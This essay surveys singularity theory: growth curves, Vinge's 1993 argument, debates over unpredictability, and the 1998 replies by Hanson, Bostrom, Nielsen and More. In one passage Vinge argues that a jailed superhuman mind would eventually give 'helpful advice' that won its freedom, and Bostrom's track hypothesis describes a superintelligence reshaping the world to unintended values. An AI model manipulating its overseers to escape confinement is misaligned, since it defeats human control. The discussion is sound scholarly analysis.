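# The turning point in singularity theory, and why its timing and speed are hard to predict

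## What the turning point is meant to be

The technological singularity is a supposed transition in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human, changes the world faster than people can follow or foresee. Writers who expect it believe progress will reach a turning point, a moment or period when it changes character and the transition begins. They disagree about when this will happen and how long it will take. Some have named a year, and one group named a day. Others expect a change spread over decades, and in 2026 several leaders of AI companies said the transition had already begun.

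The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, who had helped to found game theory and the theory of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. All this seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave the subject one sentence and did not separate his own words from von Neumann's. He did not mention thinking machines, a date or a rate of change.

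In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. The simplest kind is a pole, where the function's value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at zero. However close one gets to an essential singularity, the function still comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so its behavior near the point can't be used to predict a value there. Von Neumann certainly knew the difference. If he meant "essential" technically, he was picturing a future that nobody could predict from the past, which is different from infinite speed. Ulam left no clue as to whether von Neumann meant the word that way.

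According to Ulam, von Neumann made forecasts by carrying history forward through "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about its military course, were right. After the war, he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

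The remark that Ulam reported conflates three questions: when the turning point will come, how fast things will change afterwards, and what anyone can know today about the world beyond it. Answering one does not answer the others. Superhuman AI could arrive in 2030 and take fifty years to remake the economy, or arrive in 2100 and remake it in a week. Nor does the speed of change determine how predictable it is. Engineers can compute a fast rocket's path in advance, while most forecasters fail to predict even a slow-moving stock market.

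In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson found out how easily people mix these questions up. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on the singularity as understood by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay had made the term popular. Thirteen people wrote comments, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson eventually gave up. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would then change, but that those opinions were not part of his concept. The concept itself seemed to be only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

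### Four curves

Much of the argument about dates and speeds depends on the shape of the growth curve, which is usually one of four. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off below a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

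The table follows an imaginary quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years, whichever curve it is on.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | no value | 7.4 |
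| 60 | 7 | 64 | no value | 9.4 |

If t is the number of years, the linear column is 1 + t/10, the exponential is 2^(t/10), the hyperbolic is 20/(20 − t) and the logistic is 10/(1 + 9 × (4/9)^(t/10)).

The value in the hyperbolic column doubles after ten years, then after another five, then two and a half, and so on. These intervals add up to twenty years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before year 20. That date is its finite-time singularity. An exponential curve has no such singularity because its value, however large, is finite on every date.

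The curves differ in how strongly growth reinforces itself. Anders Sandberg's 2010 review, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ. Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 0, existing knowledge has no effect on growth, and X rises in a straight line. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic column in the table uses φ = 2.

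The date is very sensitive to that exponent. If X starts at 1 and initially grows by 7 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after about 14 years when φ is 2 and about 143 years when φ is 1.1. When φ is 1, it never reaches infinity. Predicting the date therefore requires knowing φ quite precisely, and nobody knows it that precisely for something as vague as "knowledge" or "technology".

Hardly anyone thinks that a real quantity would become infinite. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models with those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, where they mark the limit of the theory's use. Close to the date when a model predicts infinity, some factor that the model leaves out will start to matter. Vinge made a similar point in his 1998 replies. He had borrowed the word "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed,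 and he said he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

Logistic growth raises a different difficulty, which is that its early stages look exponential. Sandberg gives its equation as X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is a ceiling and r is a growth constant. While X is small, the gap K − X hardly changes, and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. In the table, all four columns lie between 1.3 and 1.5 in year 5, and ordinary measurement error would be larger than the differences between them. An observer in year 10 could fit any of the four curves to the record, and the resulting forecasts would range from slow improvement to infinity. Watching one technology level off doesn't settle which curve is right, since a newer technology may take over as the old one slows. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, drew progress in computer hardware this way, as a curve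 lying on top of the curves of individual technologies.

### Jumps, bends and steep stretches

Many accounts of the turning point predict a discontinuity, a jump or sudden change of rate that does not appear earlier in a trend.

The exponential column stands at 4 in year 20. If the value rises overnight to 12 and then goes back to doubling every ten years, that is a jump. If it instead starts doubling every year, reaching 8 in year 21 and 16 in year 22, that is a change of slope, and the line bends sharply but has no gap. Both count as discontinuities, because someone who had fitted the first twenty years perfectly would get year 22 badly wrong.

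The same curve adds about 0.07 in its first year and about 73 in the year after its hundredth. On an ordinary chart it looks flat for decades and then very steep, but the quantity doubles every ten years throughout, including where the steep part seems to begin. A chart that gives equal height to each doubling would show a straight line. A steep stretch is not by itself a discontinuity, however dramatic it feels to live through.

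The hyperbolic curve is also smooth, since its formula at year 0 already determines the value of 20 in year 19. But nothing real can follow the curve through year 20, so anything that has been growing hyperbolically must leave it before then. It might leap into some new kind of growth or it might slow down, and the formula doesn't show which.

Whether there is a break also depends on what one measures. If a river rises steadily by a centimetre an hour, its level shows no discontinuity, but the depth of water in the town behind the levee jumps when the river comes over the top. Sandberg describes a similar case, which he calls "linear takeover" and credits to a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence grows by equal steps from a very low start. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences well below it,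 so they see little happening for years. When machines cross the narrow human range, people see a leap, even though progress has not sped up.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* follows a 2012 formulation by Eden and colleagues, in which a singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. This formulation is useful because it makes the discontinuity a separate claim that needs its own argument. Some popular definitions assume the discontinuity instead. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes an unprecedented "radical discontinuity" part of the word's meaning, so the definition already settles whether a singularity would involve one.

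### What the word has been used for

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the thirteen people who answered Hanson's invitation in 1998, complained that "the singularity" meant different things to different authors, and sometimes to the same author on different occasions. He identified three meanings: that change will become extremely fast (verticality), that minds far beyond the best human ones will exist (superintelligence), and that we cannot know what comes after (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of the definition.

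In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) had already objected to defining a singularity by unpredictability. He pointed out that such a singularity is relative to the observer, because it would not occur for anyone who found a way to make some meaningful prediction, even if everything else about the world looked like a singularity. He suggested calling that idea "the horizon" instead.

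Yudkowsky made a similar division in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), nine years after Hanson's exchange. He sorted writers on the subject into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The Accelerating Change school observes that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, even though technological progress speeds up further progress. In its strong version, it claims that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive. The Event Horizon school points out that human brains have produced all progress so far, and argues that the future will be different in kind once technology improves on those brains. In its strong version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting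 what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as capable. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that smarter minds will make still smarter ones. In its strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was someone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that no such description is possible. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, since superhuman designers would not keep to a human timetable.

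The schools also disagree about what the turning point is. On a smooth exponential, no point is special, so the turning point is only the date when the curve crosses some level that people care about. In an intelligence explosion, it is the moment when each improvement starts to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement, and the trend might well bend sharply after that. The Event Horizon claim is about what forecasters can know, and it doesn't imply any particular shape for the curve. Evidence for one school's turning point may therefore give no reason to expect another's.

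Sandberg's review lists nine meanings. They include the familiar ones of accelerating change, technology that speeds up its own development, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and the prediction horizon. The review also lists a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and infinite progress, which Sandberg notes few people, if any, find plausible. He thought most usage fell into three groups, close to Bostrom's.

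The remaining item on his list is the inflexion point, where growth on a logistic curve stops speeding up and begins to slow. In the table that happens in about year 27, when the quantity reaches 5, half its ceiling. Members of the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists active in the 1990s, used the word in this sense. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, expected limits such as the speed of light to slow progress in the end, so there had to be a single time when it was fastest. Yudkowsky asked what made the point interesting apart from its definition, and what was supposed to follow from it. The objection is fair, but the usage also has a practical consequence, because someone who announces the turning point in this sense is announcing the start of the slowdown.

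The term "singularity" has so many meanings that people can give very different dates for it without disagreeing about any fact, as in these examples. Sandberg cites a study by D. J. LePoire that fitted S-curves to the history of physics and found the midpoint in 1925. If the singularity is an inflexion point, physics passed it a century ago. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that firms and markets already produce things that no single mind can grasp, and that the singularity, in the sense of superhuman accomplishments, had either happened or was in progress. The Extropians' most common guess was around 2035.

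Suppose a forecaster predicts the singularity for 2040, and in that year machines outthink the best human researchers, the world economy grows by 4 per cent, and analysts foresee the following year about as well as they ever did. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has arrived, but without verticality or unpredictability. The forecaster can claim success while a critic claims failure, and no measurement will show which of them is right. Bostrom asked Vinge almost the same question, whether such a case would mean that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. He called the question purely verbal, so someone has to settle what the word means before the forecast date.

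A checkable forecast would name a quantity, the level or change in rate that counts, and a deadline. The prediction horizon is the hardest of the meanings to define this way. Krieger and colleagues remarked that one would expect the horizon to move forward as time passes, so people who reached the predicted year would find it still ahead of them.

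## Vinge's 1993 essay and the claim that the future beyond is unknowable

Vernor Vinge came to the idea of the singularity through a story he couldn't write. In his "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), experimenters raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence. The important sequel would have followed the first human to get the same treatment. When Vinge tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a recollection reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from the online AI reference work Arbital, Vinge said he had simply extrapolated a technology and found himself falling into an abyss. He thought writers met the same problem whenever they imagined minds greater than their own.

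Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and published the idea in January 1983 in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. Transpolitica reprints a passage in which he describes a "stone wall" not far ahead that blocks any clear view of the future. He expected that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. According to the extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in the intervening years, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In 2001, Vinge explained how his idea differed from von Neumann's. Both men expected a situation that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann attributed it to technological progress in general, and Vinge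 to the creation of something smarter than humans.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the full case at a symposium that NASA helped sponsor. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

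Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But he also said that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, so all three could stall if hardware stopped improving.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His source for the hardware curve was *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations per second and worked out how much computation a dollar had bought at various times, starting with a person doing sums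 by hand. On his chart, as Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) describes it, the line for machines crossed the line for the human brain in 2028.

Moravec's chart shows only computing power, and Vinge knew that a mind also needs software. He expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware trend can therefore suggest a date before which superhuman AI is unlikely, but not a latest date, because the chart doesn't show how long the software will take.

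Even the hardware date depended on a guess about the brain. Vinge described a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years, in 2007, and the larger one in 50 years, in 2042. Estimates of the brain's power could therefore differ by a factor of ten million and still give dates only 35 years apart. This makes the forecast look more certain than the estimates behind it, and the forecast holds only if the doubling continues.

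Vinge later warned against this kind of forecasting. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised computer professionals not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to work out several scenarios instead. Yet Vinge (2010) kept the same forecast window, which runs until 2030. He died in 2024. Infobae reported in July 2026 that Moravec thought his own forecast was more or less on track. In October, the subtitle of economist John Quiggin's blog post *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) put superhuman AI, like fusion power, 20 years away.

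To explain why such minds would change so much, Vinge compared ways of solving problems. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself. If the climate turns cold, a species grows thicker fur only because, over many generations, animals with thin fur leave fewer young. People can test solutions in their heads. Someone can imagine a night outdoors without a coat and make one, solving in days a problem that may take selection thousands of years. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. They could also create even more intelligent minds in even less time, a feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965.

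The analogy gives a reason to expect faster change, but no particular speed. A mind that simulates quickly still has to know how the world works, and where it doesn't know, it may have to wait for an experiment. Vinge's examples range from hours to decades. In 1993 he cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes take hours. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* allowed for both a "soft takeoff" lasting years and a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a better comparison than the rise of humans. A great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years in that explosion, about half a billion years ago, and he thought the coming era could see as much variety in decades.

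Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise perhaps even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. This is compatible with his dated forecast, just as a geologist can expect a large earthquake on a fault within thirty years and still be surprised when it comes. David Wood, who defends the idea of the singularity in Transpolitica, makes a related point using the example of a nuclear bomb triggered by radioactive decay. The explosion would predictably be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen.

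Vinge did expect some signs before the singularity. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, new ideas seemed to take decades to spread. By 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Vinge believed that science-fiction writers had felt the first concrete impact. Those who seriously tried to work out what technology might do could once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" close to the present. Their trouble is weak evidence that the future is unknowable, because a novelist needs much more detail than a forecaster. The novelist has to invent what a superhuman character says and does in each scene, while a forecaster may only want to know whether such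 beings will exist or who will hold power. Writers also found ways around the problem. In 2005 Vinge estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had superhuman players in the background, and said that some authors raised the possibility only to explain why they could keep it partly offstage.

### Signs that it will not come

Vinge also considered what people would see if he was wrong, either because Roger Penrose and John Searle, two critics of machine intelligence, were right or because brains were vastly more powerful than most researchers thought. In that case, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this would probably look like a golden age, and it would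 also be the end of progress.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the failure in more detail. Software projects that tried to use the growing power of hardware would fail so badly that people would have to abandon them. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would fail even though no physical barrier was in sight. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would keep improving the longest. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", Vinge pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

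In his 2005 talk, Vinge had offered a half-joking law for such a future, under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Suppose hardware power H doubles every two years and software effectiveness is S = log₂ H. Each doubling of H adds 1 to S, so exponential progress in hardware yields only linear progress in software. Making hardware a million times more powerful raises S by about 20.

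People can check these signs, unlike much else in the essay. Wood notes in Transpolitica that the miniaturisation of transistors has slowed, but he also describes how neural networks went from a fringe activity to the centre of AI after breakthroughs around 2012. These programs make heavy use of extra computing power, so software did benefit from better hardware, and the chain of failures Vinge described did not occur. That counts in favour of his forecast that superhuman AI will come, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can know what will happen afterwards.

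### Three reasons for not knowing

Vinge's claims about how much we can know of the future beyond the singularity vary in strength. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2007 he compared our ability to imagine later events to a flatworm's ability to imagine opera. But in both of his 2005 talks he claimed only that what came afterwards would be less knowable or predictable than what came before, which is much easier to defend.

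The claim is difficult partly because Vinge had several reasons for expecting the future to be unpredictable and did not separate them. In a few paragraphs of the 1993 essay, he moves from greater intelligence to a runaway "in the blink of an eye", and then to a point where "our models must be discarded". Broderick (2012), a later defender, likewise describes a curve of change remaking the future into forms we cannot begin to imagine. A future can be hard to predict because of who is acting in it, because old patterns have stopped holding, or because a lot happens in a short time, and each of these reasons needs its own premise.

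One argument that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable is that a lesser mind can't predict a greater mind's choices. Suppose a weak chess player could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. He could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves he predicted. Since he doesn't play that well, he can't always predict its moves.

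This argument works only where perfect play is out of reach, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategies can already play perfectly, so a superhuman mind would have no better moves to find. The argument also assumes that the weaker player has limited time. A reader points out in a comment on the same page that someone could in principle carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves. But if a program examines 100 million positions per second, a person who checks one position per second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its work.

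Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is like a human mind running much faster, from a "strongly" superhuman mind, which is better in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. People could eventually follow a weakly superhuman mind's reasoning, even if too late for it to be useful. The comparison with opera and flatworms applies only to strongly superhuman minds. Vinge's analogy with natural selection, which is about faster simulation, doesn't show that such minds are possible.

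The argument also assumes that the greater minds' choices will determine whatever the forecaster wants to know. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2100, for example, without knowing what any superhuman mind will think, unless such a mind could change the Moon's orbit.

The argument about old patterns is that models fitted to the past can fail outside the range in which people tested them. Someone who has only seen water between 10 and 90 degrees Celsius might measure how it shrinks as it cools and predict that at minus 10 it will be a slightly denser liquid. But water starts to expand below about 4 degrees, and at zero it turns into ice, which is less dense than the liquid. The failure of this prediction doesn't make ice unknowable, because someone who understood how water molecules fit together might have predicted it.

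Applying this to the singularity requires assuming that superhuman minds would change the processes behind the trends that people now extrapolate. That is plausible for the rate of invention, which has so far depended on human brains, but much less plausible for the speed of light. If the assumption holds, past trends are a poor guide to what those processes will produce, though some models might still work. In the recollection reprinted by Arbital, Vinge wrote that "new models must be applied" when extrapolation breaks down. In 1998, his critics took up the separate question of whether such a breakdown would amount to a break in history.

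Faster change can also reduce how far ahead people can see, even without superhuman minds. In a 1989 passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the writer Marc Stiegler described the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. Suppose a forecaster can foresee only the next ten important inventions. If one invention arrives each year, the forecaster can see ten years ahead. If ten arrive each year, the forecaster can see one year ahead, and if a thousand arrive, less than four days.

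This argument assumes that people can foresee a certain number of events, however quickly they come. That is reasonable when each invention depends on the one before, but it isn't true of everything. Statisticians can estimate how many 20-year-olds a country will have in 2040 by counting its children today, and faster invention makes little difference to that estimate unless it affects births, deaths or migration. Even where the assumption holds, faster change only shortens how far ahead people can see. That distance would shrink to nothing only if change became infinitely fast, and Vinge didn't expect anything to become infinite, so the argument doesn't establish a particular date beyond which the future is unknowable.

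Each of these reasons can apply without the others. A superhuman mind that acted once a century might make baffling choices while the world stayed slow and mostly predictable. Human engineers could speed up so much that forecasters could not keep up. A plague could overturn the old trends without any new invention.

In Transpolitica, Wood adds another reason, from an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. At what Maxwell called singular points, a tiny cause decides between very different results, as when a nudge determines which of two valleys a rock rolls into. Nobody can predict the outcome without knowing about the nudge. But the argument requires evidence that the world is balanced between two such outcomes, and the existence of a superhuman mind doesn't provide it. A sufficiently powerful mind might even make the result less sensitive to small accidents by correcting for them.

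### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

The strong Event Horizon claim, as Yudkowsky put it in his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the argument about Deep Blue from single moves to the whole future. Another of Yudkowsky's chess examples shows why this doesn't follow.

In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, Kasparov plays Mr. G, a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell their levels of skill apart. If he had to guess the next move, he would pick the best one he could find, whichever of them was playing. But he believes Kasparov is better, so he predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against that belief.

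He gives a second example in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive even though he can't predict a single turn. To predict the arrival, he must know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where they start.

Arbital makes the point more precise with a test. Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue and give a probability for each of its possible next moves. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but your forecast for the game is different. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered, and you should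 expect to win sooner. Your probabilities for the next move therefore leave out some of what you know about Deep Blue from its aim and skill.

Later game-playing programs have fitted this pattern. According to the Future of Life Institute, professional Go players thought AlphaGo was making mistakes when its moves were better than they realised. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum imagines the world's chess grandmasters working together against AlphaZero, with a whole day for each move. The contributor would bet their life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before the humans won one, despite being unable to follow its play.

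You can predict a result without predicting the steps even when no clever opponent is involved. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20 degrees. You can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people come in.

The chess example therefore shows that we can still forecast results if we know what a mind is trying to do, have good reason to think it can do it, and see nobody able to stop it. Vinge made such a forecast when he argued that nobody could safely keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by jailers who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the jailers would be about 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom, and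 he did not need to know what the advice would be. He could not have made this argument if the world beyond the singularity were completely unknowable.

In chess, the rules define the goal. Outside chess, people may not know what a superhuman mind wants, and then they can't use its skill to predict the result. Some predictions are still possible. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. An observer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens want the electricity for. Similarly, one might expect a superhuman mind to gather energy, because energy is useful for many purposes. But one still wouldn't know what it would do with the energy, which is likely to matter more to everyone else.

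The example doesn't help us predict methods either. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. The real world has no agreed list of legal moves. Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to eleventh-century people who want to cool a house. They might think of running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the drawing as a solution because they don't know the facts that make it work. People who tried to list everything a superhuman mind could do might leave out its best option for the same reason.

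The chess example also doesn't help predict the winner when Kasparov plays someone just as good, even if we know that both are brilliant. A future with several superhuman minds that want different things would pose the same problem. Timing is also hard to predict, since someone certain that Kasparov will beat a beginner still doesn't know whether it will take 15 moves or 40.

The side effects of a plan are often just as hard to predict. The passenger can be sure of reaching the airport, but someone who lives in the city may care only whether the car will come down their street, which the passenger can't predict. A chess player who expects to lose to Deep Blue likewise has no idea which pieces will still be on the board at the end. Human life after the singularity is similarly hard to predict, unless it is part of what the superhuman minds are trying to bring about.

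## The 1998 replies to Vinge: does an unpredictable future mean a break?

When Vinge talked about the singularity in the 1990s, most sceptics told him that nobody would build a machine as intelligent as a human. But most of the thirteen people who answered Hanson in 1998 accepted that superhuman minds might come. Vinge remarked that they objected most often to his claim that such minds would be unknowable.

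Some who replied to Vinge in 1998 also doubted that history would break when smarter-than-human minds arrived. A future can be unpredictable without a break, just as a road can continue past the top of a hill where a driver can't see it. Vinge's image of an opaque wall across the future suggests both unpredictability and a break, because a wall blocks the road as well as the view.

### A fog in place of a wall

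In his own comment, Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon and that our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". In fog, visibility falls gradually with distance instead of ending at a particular point, and more comes into view as one moves forward. Hanson allowed that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee.

Vinge had said that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that this comparison ranks all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none of them can understand one much higher on it. He thought the ability to think abstractly at all mattered more. A goldfish can't follow even the simplest explanation of human life because it has no general language. People have one, along with sciences of mind that describe minds unlike their own, and groups of people already understand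 things that none of their members understands alone.

Hanson's example was the quantum computer, which researchers had learned a great deal about in a few years of serious study. The example supports only his point about understanding, because a student can learn how a quantum computer works without being able to predict its answer.

In the mailing-list debate recorded by Finney and colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney made a related argument about insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts amount to a rough model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies flee from large animals, and some of the people they flee from want to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have lived off humans successfully without knowing what a human is. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, even if their thoughts were far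 beyond us.

His analogy also shows that such predictions might be worth little. A butterfly's instinct to flee from a hand doesn't help it foresee that a farmer is about to drain the marsh where it lives.

Bostrom, who had separated unpredictability from speed and superintelligence, pointed out that Vinge's claim of unpredictability was a strong one. Vinge's word "unknowable" means that nobody could know more about the world after the singularity, which goes further than saying that people know little about it. Bostrom thought this would leave people with no reason to try to make the singularity go well. An engineer choosing between a careful design and a reckless one would have no grounds for preferring either, because nobody could say how the choice would affect what came later.

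Bostrom then made some predictions himself. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the colonised region would be 100 light years across after a century. If several independent powers were competing, he thought some of their behaviour would be predictable from economics.

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was his track hypothesis. He argued that because people will create the first superintelligence, they should be able to influence its values, and its technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and work out what the world would look like if each were satisfied as fully as possible. History would settle onto one of these tracks and follow it to the end. If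 the value were pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out what that is, and that perhaps nobody today could imagine living in such a world.

The hypothesis depends on the builders giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom thought only a serious mistake would prevent this. If such mistakes are easy to make, the forecaster's list has to include values that nobody wanted, and it becomes too long to be much use. Bostrom could imagine a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he couldn't see why anyone would build it.

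Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, asked what it means to predict something. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability of winning. On this view, people can make predictions whenever they have good reason to think some futures more likely than others, and a future is completely unpredictable only if there is no reason to favour any possibility.

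Nielsen thought that science could at least exclude some futures. Special relativity gives strong reasons to think that no one, not even a superhuman mind, can send a signal faster than light. Researchers can also find new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states.

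Computer science sets limits too. Nielsen's example was the Succinct Circuit Value problem, in which a short description specifies an enormous logic circuit and the task is to work out the circuit's output. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, however intelligent the program it runs. Suppose a problem of this kind takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the description. When n is 200, a machine that performs 10³⁰ steps per second would need about 5 × 10²² years, trillions of times the age of the universe.

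Nielsen conceded that these limits were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Knowing the speed of light, for example, is little help in predicting whether there will still be elections. His examples refute the claim that nothing can be known, but they leave most of what people care about in Hanson's fog.

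### Sudden minds and gradual effects

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, disputed that there would be a break. He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that far superhuman minds would follow quickly or could change the world overnight. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with continuous effects even if superintelligence arrived suddenly.

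A sudden cause can have gradual effects. Suppose an AI suddenly finds a way to double the output of every factory, but firms can rebuild only 5 per cent of their factories each year. If total output was steady at 100, it rises to 105 after one year, 110 after two and 200 after twenty.

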